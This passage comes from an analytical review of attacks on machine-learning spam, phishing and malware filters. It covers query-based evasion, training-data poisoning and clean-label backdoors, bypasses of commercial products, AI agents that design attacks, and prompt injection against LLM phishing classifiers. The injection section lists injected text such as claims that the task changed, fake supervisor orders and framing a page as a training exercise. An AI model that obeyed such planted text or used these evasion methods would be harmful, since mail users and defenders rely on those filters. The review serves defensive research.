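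The false-alarm rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines them both as the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. Each test mixed 7,000 harmless pictures with the first 50 queries of an attack, so a rate of 6% could mean about 420 false alarms or about 3. The larger number is more likely. Under the second definition, the detection rate would also be a share of the flagged queries, so the two rates would have to add up to 100%, and they do not.

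The tests were also difficult for Blacklight because 2,000 of the harmless pictures were camera stills, which caused most of its false alarms. But a mail filter that looked only for similarity would have the same problem, because newsletters, receipts and delivery notices go out in thousands of nearly identical copies.

The new detector applies the second test only after at least 15 similar queries. On average, it recognised an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That would be early enough to stop an attack that takes thousands of queries, but the newest attacks sometimes finish in fewer than 50. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. Lee and colleagues also found a simple way past Blacklight, and they hide some random choices in their own detector to make it harder for attackers to learn what counts as similar. They report that it withstood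 OARS but did not test it against the attack by Liu and colleagues, so it's unclear whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

Stateful detection also undermines attacks designed to get fewer queries flagged. An attacker who approaches the boundary in 10,000 small steps sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider such detectors. If a defender watches for both flagged queries and similar ones, the attacker can reduce one risk only by increasing the other.

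### What persistence adds

An attacker may also succeed by trying often enough. If each query succeeds with probability p, and the queries are independent, the probability that at least one of n queries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 queries and 99% for 500. This calculation is the best argument for worrying about automation, since a program can send 500 messages as easily as 5.

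The calculation assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that each failed query ends the attack with probability d, perhaps because the defender closes the account and blocks the sender. Each query then has three possible results: it succeeds, with probability p; it fails and ends the attack, with probability (1 − p)d; or it fails and the attacker tries again. Trying again only postpones the outcome, so the probability of eventual success is

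p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time. Raising d to 0.1 lowers the success rate to 9%, however fast the attacker's software is.

Variants of one message tend to succeed or fail together, so the queries are not independent. Suppose that half of all filters let through 2% of the variants and the other half let through none. The average success rate per query is 1%. If the queries were independent, 500 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Here the chance is only about 50%, because more queries don't help against a filter that blocks every variant.

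An attacker who learns from failures can do better than independent guessing. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), LLMs tried to manipulate LLM agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers changed tactics after each response, while the agents started afresh each round. The attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9 to 16.8% within 15 rounds. Persistence clearly helped, but it's less clear that learning did, because independent attempts with a 1% success rate would reach 14% after 15 rounds. If the true first-round rate was 0.1%, repetition alone would give only 1.5%, so learning must account for most of the successes.

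Retraining a filter every day does little to hinder an attacker who guesses at random, as long as the chance that a guess succeeds stays the same. It is a much greater obstacle to an attacker who is tracing the filter's decision boundary, because each step depends on the filter's earlier answers. If the defender retrains on the flagged queries, a random guess may also become less likely to succeed as the attack goes on.

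Losing an account ends the attack only if the attacker can't open another. At p = 0.01 and d = 0.1, each account has a 9% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average. If an account costs a few cents, banning accounts adds little to the cost of the attack. A detector that links the accounts restores the deterrent, which is why it matters that Blacklight compares queries across all users.

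**Substitute models.** An attacker can test messages on a private copy of the filter, or on private accounts like those some criminals keep, and send the real filter only the ones that pass. Those messages can have a much higher chance (p) of getting through. Xu and colleagues found that 388 of 500 malicious PDFs evolved to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but only 2 of 500 evolved to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost. If those shares are used as p, attempts are independent, and each flagged query has a 10% chance of ending the attack (d = 0.1), the probability of eventual success is 97% against PDFrate and 4% against Hidost. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training a substitute on the real filter's verdicts is riskier, because the attacker needs examples of blocked inputs and so has to send some queries that are flagged.

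### AI systems that design the attack

The attacks above repeat a procedure that people designed, but researchers have also tested whether AI can design attacks. *L-AutoDA* (2024) used language models to write new decision-based attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing attacks, though the agents could see the models' inner workings and did much worse without a library of earlier attacks.

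*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test for classifiers. It contains 75 defences against small changes to pictures that fool image classifiers. Of these, 51 use code from real research projects, and 24 are tidy versions from an online course. An AI agent gets the code and 1,000 pictures and has to alter the pictures within a set limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

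General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that worked in four stages. It had to get the defence running, rewrite it so that software could calculate how each pixel affected the output, make one small change to the picture in the most promising direction, and then repeat such changes many times. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. It failed at the first stage on 20 of the 40 defences it did not break, most often because they processed the picture in complicated ways that it could not convert into the form it needed. Later failures mostly came from parts of a defence that blocked the pixel calculation or made its results misleading. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library.

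Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a later version of the paper, gives higher scores:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

These scores date from July 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. In the earlier version, attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, and attacking all 75 took 24 to 56 hours on one machine, or about 20 to 45 minutes each. At $0.51 a try and a 13% success rate, breaking a real defence cost about $4 on average.

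Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. A larger limitation is that these were white-box attacks. The agent had the defence's code and could test it privately without limit, so the results measure the cost of designing an attack but don't show whether its queries would be flagged. They apply best to an attacker with a copy of the filter.

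Attacks on image classifiers may also be unusually easy to automate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms that need little computation break defences of image classifiers far better than any person could, whereas in most of computer security people still find the best attacks. The exceptions are problems that reduce to a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Getting an email past a filter is partly a search problem, but a program can't easily check whether the email will still persuade its reader.

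### Speed, scale and layers of defence

Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argues that attackers who can probe constantly are likely to evade even an accurate classifier eventually, and that what they learn from one classifier often works on others trained for the same task. The first formula above supports his argument when failures matter little to the attacker, and the second shows how quickly it weakens when they matter more. Lohn notes that an attacker needs only one success and can usually tolerate failure, but that every failure may reveal the attacker's methods or equipment, so more attempts mean more chances of discovery.

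Faster software is of limited use to attackers. Lohn observes that much of cyber attack and defence is already automated, and that attackers often go slowly on purpose to avoid suspicion. Platforms also limit how fast an attacker can send queries. In 2023 Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. At that rate, one account could send the 311 queries of the stealthier RayS attack in a few hours. The 23,000 or so queries of OPT with large and small steps would take about 10 days, and the 1.67 million of the version with small steps only would take nearly two years. In all these cases the time depends on the platform's limit, so faster software would not help unless the attacker also had more accounts. AI is more likely to save time on the slow human work of designing an attack, which is what *AutoAdvExBench* measures.

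Scale is a more serious problem for the defender. Lohn points out that if attackers make more attempts, defenders have to lower the success rate of each attempt, p, to keep the number of intrusions constant. With 100 independent queries and p = 0.01, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 queries, the defender has to reduce p to 0.001 to keep that chance at 63%.

Several layers of defence can achieve this if they fail independently. If each of three layers lets through one variant in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three, and an attacker with 500 queries has a 39% chance of getting at least one variant through. If the same trick works against all three, the extra two add almost no protection. Hoffman warns that differently trained models may learn the same misleading patterns, and recommends combining machine learning with other methods, such as running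 a suspicious file in a sandbox. He wrote in 2021 that laboratory attacks on malware classifiers rarely posed a real threat, because the altered files stopped working or another layer caught them. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, but the agents that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2026 usually got working programs past complete security products.

Hoffman describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in hardening a classifier, because one that ignores easily faked clues also loses information that helps it recognise ordinary attacks. The Hidost detector, which blocked many harmless files after retraining, is an extreme example.

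Hoffman also recommends detecting probes and limiting what attackers can learn from them. The second formula suggests that this can be as valuable as a better classifier. At p = 0.01 and d = 0.1, either halving each query's chance of success or doubling the chance that a failure ends the attack cuts the attacker's chance of eventual success from about 9% to about 5%. Which is better for the defender depends on the false positives each would cause.

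## Experiments that corrupt a filter's training or give it instructions

Evasion exploits errors that a filter already makes, but an attacker may also be able to create new ones. Many filters retrain on incoming mail and users' reports, so anyone who can influence that data can change what the filter learns. A filter built on an LLM also receives its own instructions and the message it is classifying as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has written into the message.

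### How correctly labelled spam can ruin a filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes by sending it email. Their attacker controlled the body of each message but not the headers, and the victim labelled every attack message as spam before the filter trained on it. The labels were correct, since the messages were junk, but training on the ordinary words in them damaged the filter.

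SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "harbour" occurs in 2 of the spams and 20 of the legitimate messages. The shares are 0.04% and 0.4%, so the word's score is 0.09. An attacker sends 100 messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word then occurs in 102 of 5,100 spams, or 2%, and its score rises to 0.83. (SpamBayes also adjusts the scores of rare words slightly, which this example ignores.) The same attack raises a common word's score less. If "meeting" occurs in 50 spams and 500 legitimate messages, its score also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23.

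Raising one word's score doesn't lower another's by much, so the attacker gains by including as many words as possible. The ideal attack message would contain every word that might occur in the victim's legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated it with either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. When the attack messages used the Usenet words, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from such a filter.

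Barreno and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 with training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poisoned. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

| Words in the attack messages | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

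The poisoned filters caught at least 98% of spam, up from 80% before the attack. A defender who watched only the detection rate would have thought the filter was improving.

The attack was easier to notice than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were enormous. In the 2008 experiment, 204 Usenet messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version.

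To poison 1% of the training data, an attacker needs about 10 messages for a personal filter trained on 1,000 messages, but 10 million for a provider's filter trained on a billion. The personal filters that Graham favoured would therefore be easier to poison, though the attacker would have to poison them one at a time.

### Why an attacker may want false positives

A spammer can benefit when a filter blocks legitimate mail, because users who keep losing messages may switch the filter off or search the spam folder for them, and either way they see more spam. In a 2008 Virus Bulletin reader poll, more than 50% of respondents said they regularly checked for legitimate mail marked as spam, and another 26% said they checked occasionally (*More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering*). Readers of a computer security publication may be more careful than most people,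 but the poll suggests that many users already had limited trust in their filters.

Other attackers want to stop a particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who doesn't want a customer to receive competitors' bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the competitors' names, products and employees, and once the filter has trained on it, the bids look like spam to it. Attackers can abuse complaint buttons for similar ends. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) uses the term "feedback weaponization" for getting a competitor's legitimate content classified as abusive.

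To test the attack on a single message, Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of a target's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. In the 2010 experiments, which poisoned only 1% of the training mail, when the attacker guessed half of the words, the filter labelled 6% of targets legitimate, 71% unsure and 23% spam.

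### Checking messages before training

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains small trial filters with and without the message, tests them on mail with known labels, and discards the message if including it causes too many extra errors. In the 2008 experiment, this defence caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

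The check again caught every such attack message in the larger test by Barreno and colleagues, and the filter then labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly. However, the check also rejected about 3% of non-attack messages. Removing these made the filter slightly worse at recognising legitimate mail but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%, so some of them had apparently been making it miss spam. The check made training about 100 times slower, although the researchers had not tried to optimise the check. They also warned that it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter needs to learn from.

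The defence was much weaker against attacks on a single email, because they mainly affect a message that hasn't arrived yet. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, the filter still failed to label 79% of the target emails as legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating the filter's two thresholds after each round of training. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so they hoped new thresholds would still separate the two. The filter stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam. But even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

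Testing new messages also requires older mail that the defender can trust. If the attack messages are already in the original training set, the defender doesn't know which part of it to trust. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) notes that trying every way to divide the set into clean and poisoned messages would take an enormous number of tests.

### Poison that looks normal

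A defender without trusted mail can discard the training examples that look most unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to survive five versions of this defence. The researchers added 3% poisoned examples to a linear spam filter's training set of 4,137 Enron messages. The filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, even though the defender discarded the most unusual 5% of the examples in each class.

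Some of the five defences look for examples that are far from their nearest neighbours. Koh and colleagues evaded these by placing several poisoned examples close together. Other defences measure how far an example is from the average spam or legitimate message. For these, the researchers calculated which examples would do the most damage while staying within the allowed distance. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who repeats two distinct examples often enough, one labelled spam and one labelled legitimate, can do as much damage to a linear filter as an attacker who uses a more varied set.

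The attacker in this experiment knew the clean training data, the test messages and the training method, and could choose the labels of the poisoned examples. A spammer would rarely have these advantages. The poisoned examples were also lists of word counts, which need not correspond to readable emails. The result shows that discarding unusual examples isn't a reliable defence, but a spammer would probably do less damage by poisoning 3% of the training data.

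Some data are also harder to poison than others. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that a classifier for handwritten ones and sevens resisted known attacks when 3% of its training data were poisoned. With data cleaning, it resisted them at 10%.

### Poisoned malware detectors

Malware detectors need a constant supply of new training files, and their makers may use other programs to label them. An altered malicious file that fools the labelling program can enter the training data as harmless. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, simulated this using malware altered by software to evade detection. The share of altered files in their test that got past the detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8% when mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data.

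The detector was clearly damaged once a fifth of the altered files added to its training data were mislabelled. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this, because its F1 score on unaltered files stayed at 99.6%. When the same altered files were labelled correctly, they made the detector harder to evade.

The rise from 26.1% to 92.8% may be unusually large because the training data contained only a few families of malware. A detector trained on the clean version of these data found only 28% of the malware in a more varied collection. When a detector was trained on clean data from that second collection, 72.9% of altered files already evaded it, so poisoning could not raise the rate by as much. Even so, the experiment shows how evasion can lead to poisoning. If a file that evades the detector is added to the training data with the wrong label, the next evasion becomes easier.

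An attacker may prefer to affect only certain files, so that the detector still works well on everything else. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a detector missed over 80% of the malware the attacker had chosen, while its other verdicts changed little. The attacker had to control 15% of the training data.

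In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar effect with 1%. The attacker gives a set of harmless files the same unusual combination of feature values, called a trigger. The files keep their correct labels, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. Malware with the same trigger then gets through.

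The most conspicuous triggers worked on 98% to 99% of the malware that a clean detector would have caught, but a program that looks for unusual data found nearly all the poisoned files. Triggers chosen in two subtler ways still worked on 79% to 99% of the malware, and the program found only 1% to 29% of the poisoned files. These success rates depended on poisoning harmless files that already resembled malware. With harmless files chosen at random from the newer of two datasets, no trigger worked more than about 17% of the time. The experiment changed only lists of features, so it's unclear how many of these triggers an attacker could build into working programs.

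A mail provider can make poisoning harder by limiting how much any one user's reports count. If it trains on a million reports and accepts at most ten from each account, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to supply 1% of them. The limit is less useful if accounts are cheap or the attacker can steal them. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) reported in *Spam or ham?* that spammers were already using bots to control large numbers of stolen webmail accounts and send false "not spam" reports. A provider therefore also has to recognise accounts that act together.

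### Messages addressed to the filter

Poisoning takes effect only after the filter retrains. Prompt injection, which places an instruction to an LLM in a message or page, can work immediately but affects only that message or page.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested it in December 2025 on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Without attacks, the models classified between 88% and 95% of a balanced set of emails correctly. The researchers then added text of six kinds to phishing emails:

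- a statement that the model's task had changed
- a claim that the email belonged to a legitimate business deal
- an order from a supposed supervisor
- an expression of complete certainty that the email was safe
- a claim that earlier warning signs were mistaken
- false technical data saying that security systems had verified the sender

They added each kind of text to 189 phishing emails, which made 1,134 tests per model. GPT-4o missed 1.1% of these emails, Grok-3 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 2.9%. The added text may not have caused all of these misses, because the 189 emails had already been rewritten to sound more professional. Without the added instructions, GPT-4o had missed 4.2% of the rewritten emails, Claude Sonnet 4 12.7% and Grok-3 none. Only Grok-3 did worse with the instructions. They seem to have made the other two models better at spotting phishing, perhaps because few honest emails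 tell the reader how to classify them.

Hasan and colleagues also added the statement about a changed task to 1,000 phishing emails that they had not rewritten. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% of them, GPT-4o 4.2% and Grok-3 12.3%. The researchers don't report how many the models missed without the statement, so these rates may include emails the models would have missed anyway. In their conclusion they give success rates of 10% to 40%, but none of their results for added instructions is above 12.3%.

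Translating emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi caused more trouble than instructions did, raising Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%.

Phishing pages give attackers more places to hide text. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, made 2,000 test pages by putting each of 25 messages in each of eight parts of imitation login pages for ten brands. Some of the text was in parts of the page's code that a browser doesn't display, and some was visible but easy to overlook. Each of the four models tested received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address. All four had recognised the pages as phishing before the researchers added the messages.

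The messages were designed to present the page as a training exercise, give the model a different role, provoke a refusal, break the format of its answer or overload it with work. Koide and colleagues counted anything other than a valid verdict of "phishing" as a successful attack. The table shows success rates with a short request to classify the page, detailed guidance on detecting phishing, and a defence designed for these attacks. The last column compares false positives on 250 legitimate websites for the short request and the defence.

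| Model | Short request | Detailed guidance | Defence | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% → 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% → 3.6% |

The rates are far higher than in the email study, partly because the two studies used different models and Koide and colleagues counted refusals and unusable answers as successful attacks. A defender could stop the attacks that cause such answers by blocking every page that produces one. That wouldn't stop the most effective kind of message, which presented the page as legitimate training or research. With the short request, this kind worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast.

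### Separating instructions from content

The defence in the table has three parts. It encloses the page's content between markers that the attacker can't predict, and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence and never as instructions. It gives the model a list of the real web addresses of well-known brands, so that a wrong address outweighs a claim that the page is a university exercise. A separate program then checks that the model's answer has the required form. For GPT-5, the defence added about three seconds per page and less than a tenth of a cent in basic model fees.

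The markers don't force the model to obey the rule, so the result still depends on the model. Gemma's false-positive rate rose to 25.2%, which would make it impractical for most users. GPT-5 did well on the imitation pages, but when Koide and colleagues added hidden messages to 25 real phishing pages, 8.9% of the attacks on GPT-5 succeeded despite the defence. For the other three models, between 20.4% and 48% succeeded.

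A separate classifier can also check for hidden instructions before the LLM reads the message. Ordinary spam filters do this poorly. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of emails containing instructions meant to hijack an LLM email agent.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a larger test, a public contest that drew 208,000 emails intended to make an LLM mail assistant misuse a tool. Fewer than 1% got through every stage, but that could still be up to about 2,000 emails. Classifiers that examined the text were the weakest defence. LLM judges did much better but cost much more to run. All the defences together caught 99.8% of attacks, and in the contest's second phase nobody got past them when they protected GPT-4o mini.

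Many of the contest emails read like ordinary work mail. Since real mail is full of instructions, a filter can't block every message that contains one. The contest also showed that models which resist a fixed set of attack messages can be more vulnerable to messages that people write themselves. That is a reason to be cautious about the low rates in the email study and GPT-5's 0.3%, because both experiments used fixed messages. Neither experiment shows how much more often hidden instructions would work if an attacker revised them in response to the model's answers, using an automated search like the one by Tan and colleagues.

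## Researchers' tests of filters in commercial use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, often on old public data. Testing a commercial product is more realistic. The vendor has usually trained its classifier on much more data, and the attacker may not know which features it measures. An input that gets past the classifier may still fail a check on the sender or against a list of known bad addresses.

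Tests of commercial filters are hard to interpret and repeat. If a message is blocked on Monday and a reworded version gets through on Tuesday, the new wording may have worked, or the vendor may have updated the filter overnight. Outside researchers often can't tell which layer blocked a message, and once the vendor changes the product, nobody can repeat the test. The results also depend heavily on whether the researchers had a copy of the filter, could see its scores, or saw only its verdicts.

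### Filters that run on the user's computer

In 2016, Google's Chrome browser checked the address of each page a user visited against lists of known malicious addresses. If the address was not on a list, a classifier on the user's computer scored the page. If the score was 0.5 or higher, Chrome requested a further check from Google's servers and blocked the page if that check identified it as phishing. Pages that scored below 0.5 skipped the server check, so a phisher who evaded the local classifier avoided both.

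Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered the local classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). It added up weights in log-odds, much like the spam filter in the worked example, but used 2,130 rules. Most rules covered one to four features, such as a phrase on the page or part of its address. The researchers could read the weights from the running browser. Google had hidden most of the features by hashing them, which turns each one into a code that nobody can practically reverse, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match. After about 26 hours of automated guessing, they had identified 815 of the 1,009 features. They could then read 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) completely and another 196 in part.

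They used these rules to alter 100 recent phishing pages, which they opened in the latest version of Chrome. All 100 passed, whether the researchers added features typical of legitimate pages or removed features typical of phishing. On average, adding 3.7 phrases was enough. Adding six phrases to one imitation of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.28. In log-odds, that is a drop from about 6.6 to about −1.0, or about 1.25 per phrase.

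Google's developers had argued that phishers could not disguise a page from their server-side classifier without making it less useful or less like the site it imitated. Liang and colleagues replied that phishers could fool the local classifier with additions hidden from visitors. Google does not appear to have responded publicly to their study. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, examined a later version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Its classifier still had 2,130 rules and 995 hashed features. Google had apparently kept the design, though it may have updated the weights.

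Lei and colleagues also found that the classifier flagged only 305 of 3,000 unaltered phishing sites. Its vulnerability to evasion therefore mattered less than the 100% evasion rate suggests, because it already missed most of these sites. Chrome's address lists may have caught some of the sites it missed.

The researchers then altered all 305 flagged pages so that they passed, without visibly changing them. This worked even when their program had access only to the classifier's scores and not to its rules. For 298 pages, the program only had to modify existing parts of the page. The other seven each needed at least 543 additions, and the most difficult needed 1,032, which took about 0.3 seconds. Google could not see these trials because they ran on a private copy of the classifier.

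The malware detector made by Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, also ran on customers' computers. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to evade the detector by studying its engine and model. According to SC Media, Cylance had made exceptions for files from a video game, perhaps to stop the product from blocking the game by mistake. Malware that contained certain text from the game could therefore pass as harmless.

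The AI Incident Database quotes Skylight's claim that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, puts the reported success rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests at 50%. The warning says the attack would take little effort at either rate because the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the malware.

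BlackBerry (2019), in *Resolution for BlackBerry Cylance Bypass*, denied that Skylight's technique was a "universal bypass" and said it defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, according to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Even so, within three days BlackBerry had corrected the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers. The company added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to tamper with.

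BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to check the fix. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's technique and others, and that the new version stopped every variant, but it doesn't give the number of variants. The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop Skylight's particular version of the attack, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for other versions. It based this on attacks against similar models in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

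### Scores in Proofpoint's mail headers

Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for organisations, could write spam scores into the headers of the messages it processed. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's record of the flaw, an attacker could collect the scores, train a substitute model on them and use it to write emails that the real filter would score more favourably. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* credits the discovery to researchers at Silent Break Security. AVID (2023), a database of AI flaws, lists their talk on it at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference.

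According to PromptRiskDB, the live system did not detect the researchers' malicious emails. NIST's record mentions delivery only as the attacker's goal and gives no success rate. It is therefore hard to tell how well the substitute predicted which real messages the live system would block.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw's severity as low (3.7 out of 10). The company said the researchers had modelled an intermediate score that the product did not use directly to block spam. It added that the "vast majority" of its customers also used a newer engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. A substitute model would go out of date quickly, and what an attacker learned from one recipient's scores might not apply to another's. Graham had hoped personal filters would make attacks harder to transfer between recipients in a similar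 way.

Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. How much this helps depends on what each update changes. If an update adds a rule against a new spam campaign but doesn't change the weights of most words, the substitute may still be useful.

Mail sent to a nonexistent address could pass through Proofpoint's filter and then bounce back to the sender with the scores attached. Proofpoint advised customers to change their settings to reject such mail earlier, and said they could also switch off the header that contained the scores. Removing the header would not make the filter less effective, though administrators would lose a way of seeing how it had scored a message. These changes keep the scores from senders but don't make the classifier harder to fool. Proofpoint later sponsored a student project on that problem at Harvey Mudd College. *Defending NLP Models Against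 Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared how well different classifiers and defences performed on altered but readable emails.

### Attacks that relied on verdicts

The Chrome, Cylance and Proofpoint attacks all used information that an ordinary sender doesn't get. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017), Sethi and Kantardzic assumed that the attacker knows the number, type and range of the features but sees only verdicts. They tested two attacks on ten datasets, allowing 1,000 queries per attack. One attack starts from an input that passes, looks for others like it and blends them. The other uses its queries to train a linear substitute model, then tests new inputs on it.

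For three of the datasets, they also tested the attacks on Google's Cloud Prediction API, a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data without revealing what kind of model it used. The 1,000 queries cost about 50 cents. Each attack then generated 2,000 new inputs, and the table shows how many the classifier labelled legitimate.

| Dataset | Accuracy of Google's model in training | Passed, blending attack | Passed, substitute attack | Accuracy of the substitute |
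|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 93% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Network intrusions | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

These rates are weak evidence about real filters. Sethi and Kantardzic supplied the training data themselves, so they were attacking a model made by Google's software, not a filter that Google used to protect anyone. They also counted every input labelled legitimate as a success without checking whether it could do any harm, so an ordinary email from a friend would have counted as a successful attack on a spam filter. The spam result suggests that this standard was easy to meet, because every input from the substitute attack passed even though the substitute classified only 48% of the original emails correctly.

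Some classifiers resisted most attacks even in this test, which was easy for the attacker. When the researchers trained a decision tree on the same spam data on their own computer, only 8% of the inputs from the blending attack and 11% of those from the substitute attack passed. Easy access to a classifier's verdicts therefore doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

Lei and colleagues ran a more realistic test on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender. TrafficLight does some of its checking on Bitdefender's servers, and the researchers knew nothing about its features. They gave it the phishing pages they had altered to fool Chrome's classifier, without adapting them to TrafficLight's verdicts. TrafficLight had detected only 32 of the 305 original pages, so the test was small.

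Of those 32 pages, 26 (81%) got past TrafficLight when the program had altered them using only the scores from Chrome's classifier. Sixteen did when the program had known Chrome's rules but not their weights, and none did when it had known both. According to the researchers, full knowledge had let the program make a few small changes that affected only Chrome's classifier. With less knowledge, it changed more of the page, including things that TrafficLight probably measured too. The failed versions also serve as a rough control, since they show that slightly altering a known page was not enough to get past TrafficLight.

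Lei and colleagues proposed comparing the structure of each new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. This method caught all 915 of their altered pages. They acknowledge that it would work poorly against a phisher who tests a page privately and publishes only the disguised version, because the defender would have no detected original to compare it with.

### Sending rewritten phishing through mail services

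Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, sent emails to test accounts and recorded where Gmail and Proofpoint put them. They also tested SpamAssassin. The larger of their two collections had 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones. GPT-4o rewrote the phishing emails to evade detectors, first with instructions alone and then with three examples as well.

The published results appear to swap the labels for phishing and legitimate mail. Only the phishing emails were rewritten, yet the number of phishing emails listed as caught stays the same, while the number of legitimate emails listed as passed falls. The table below corrects for this.

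| Filter | Original phishing missed | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 of 600 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 of 600 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 of 600 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |

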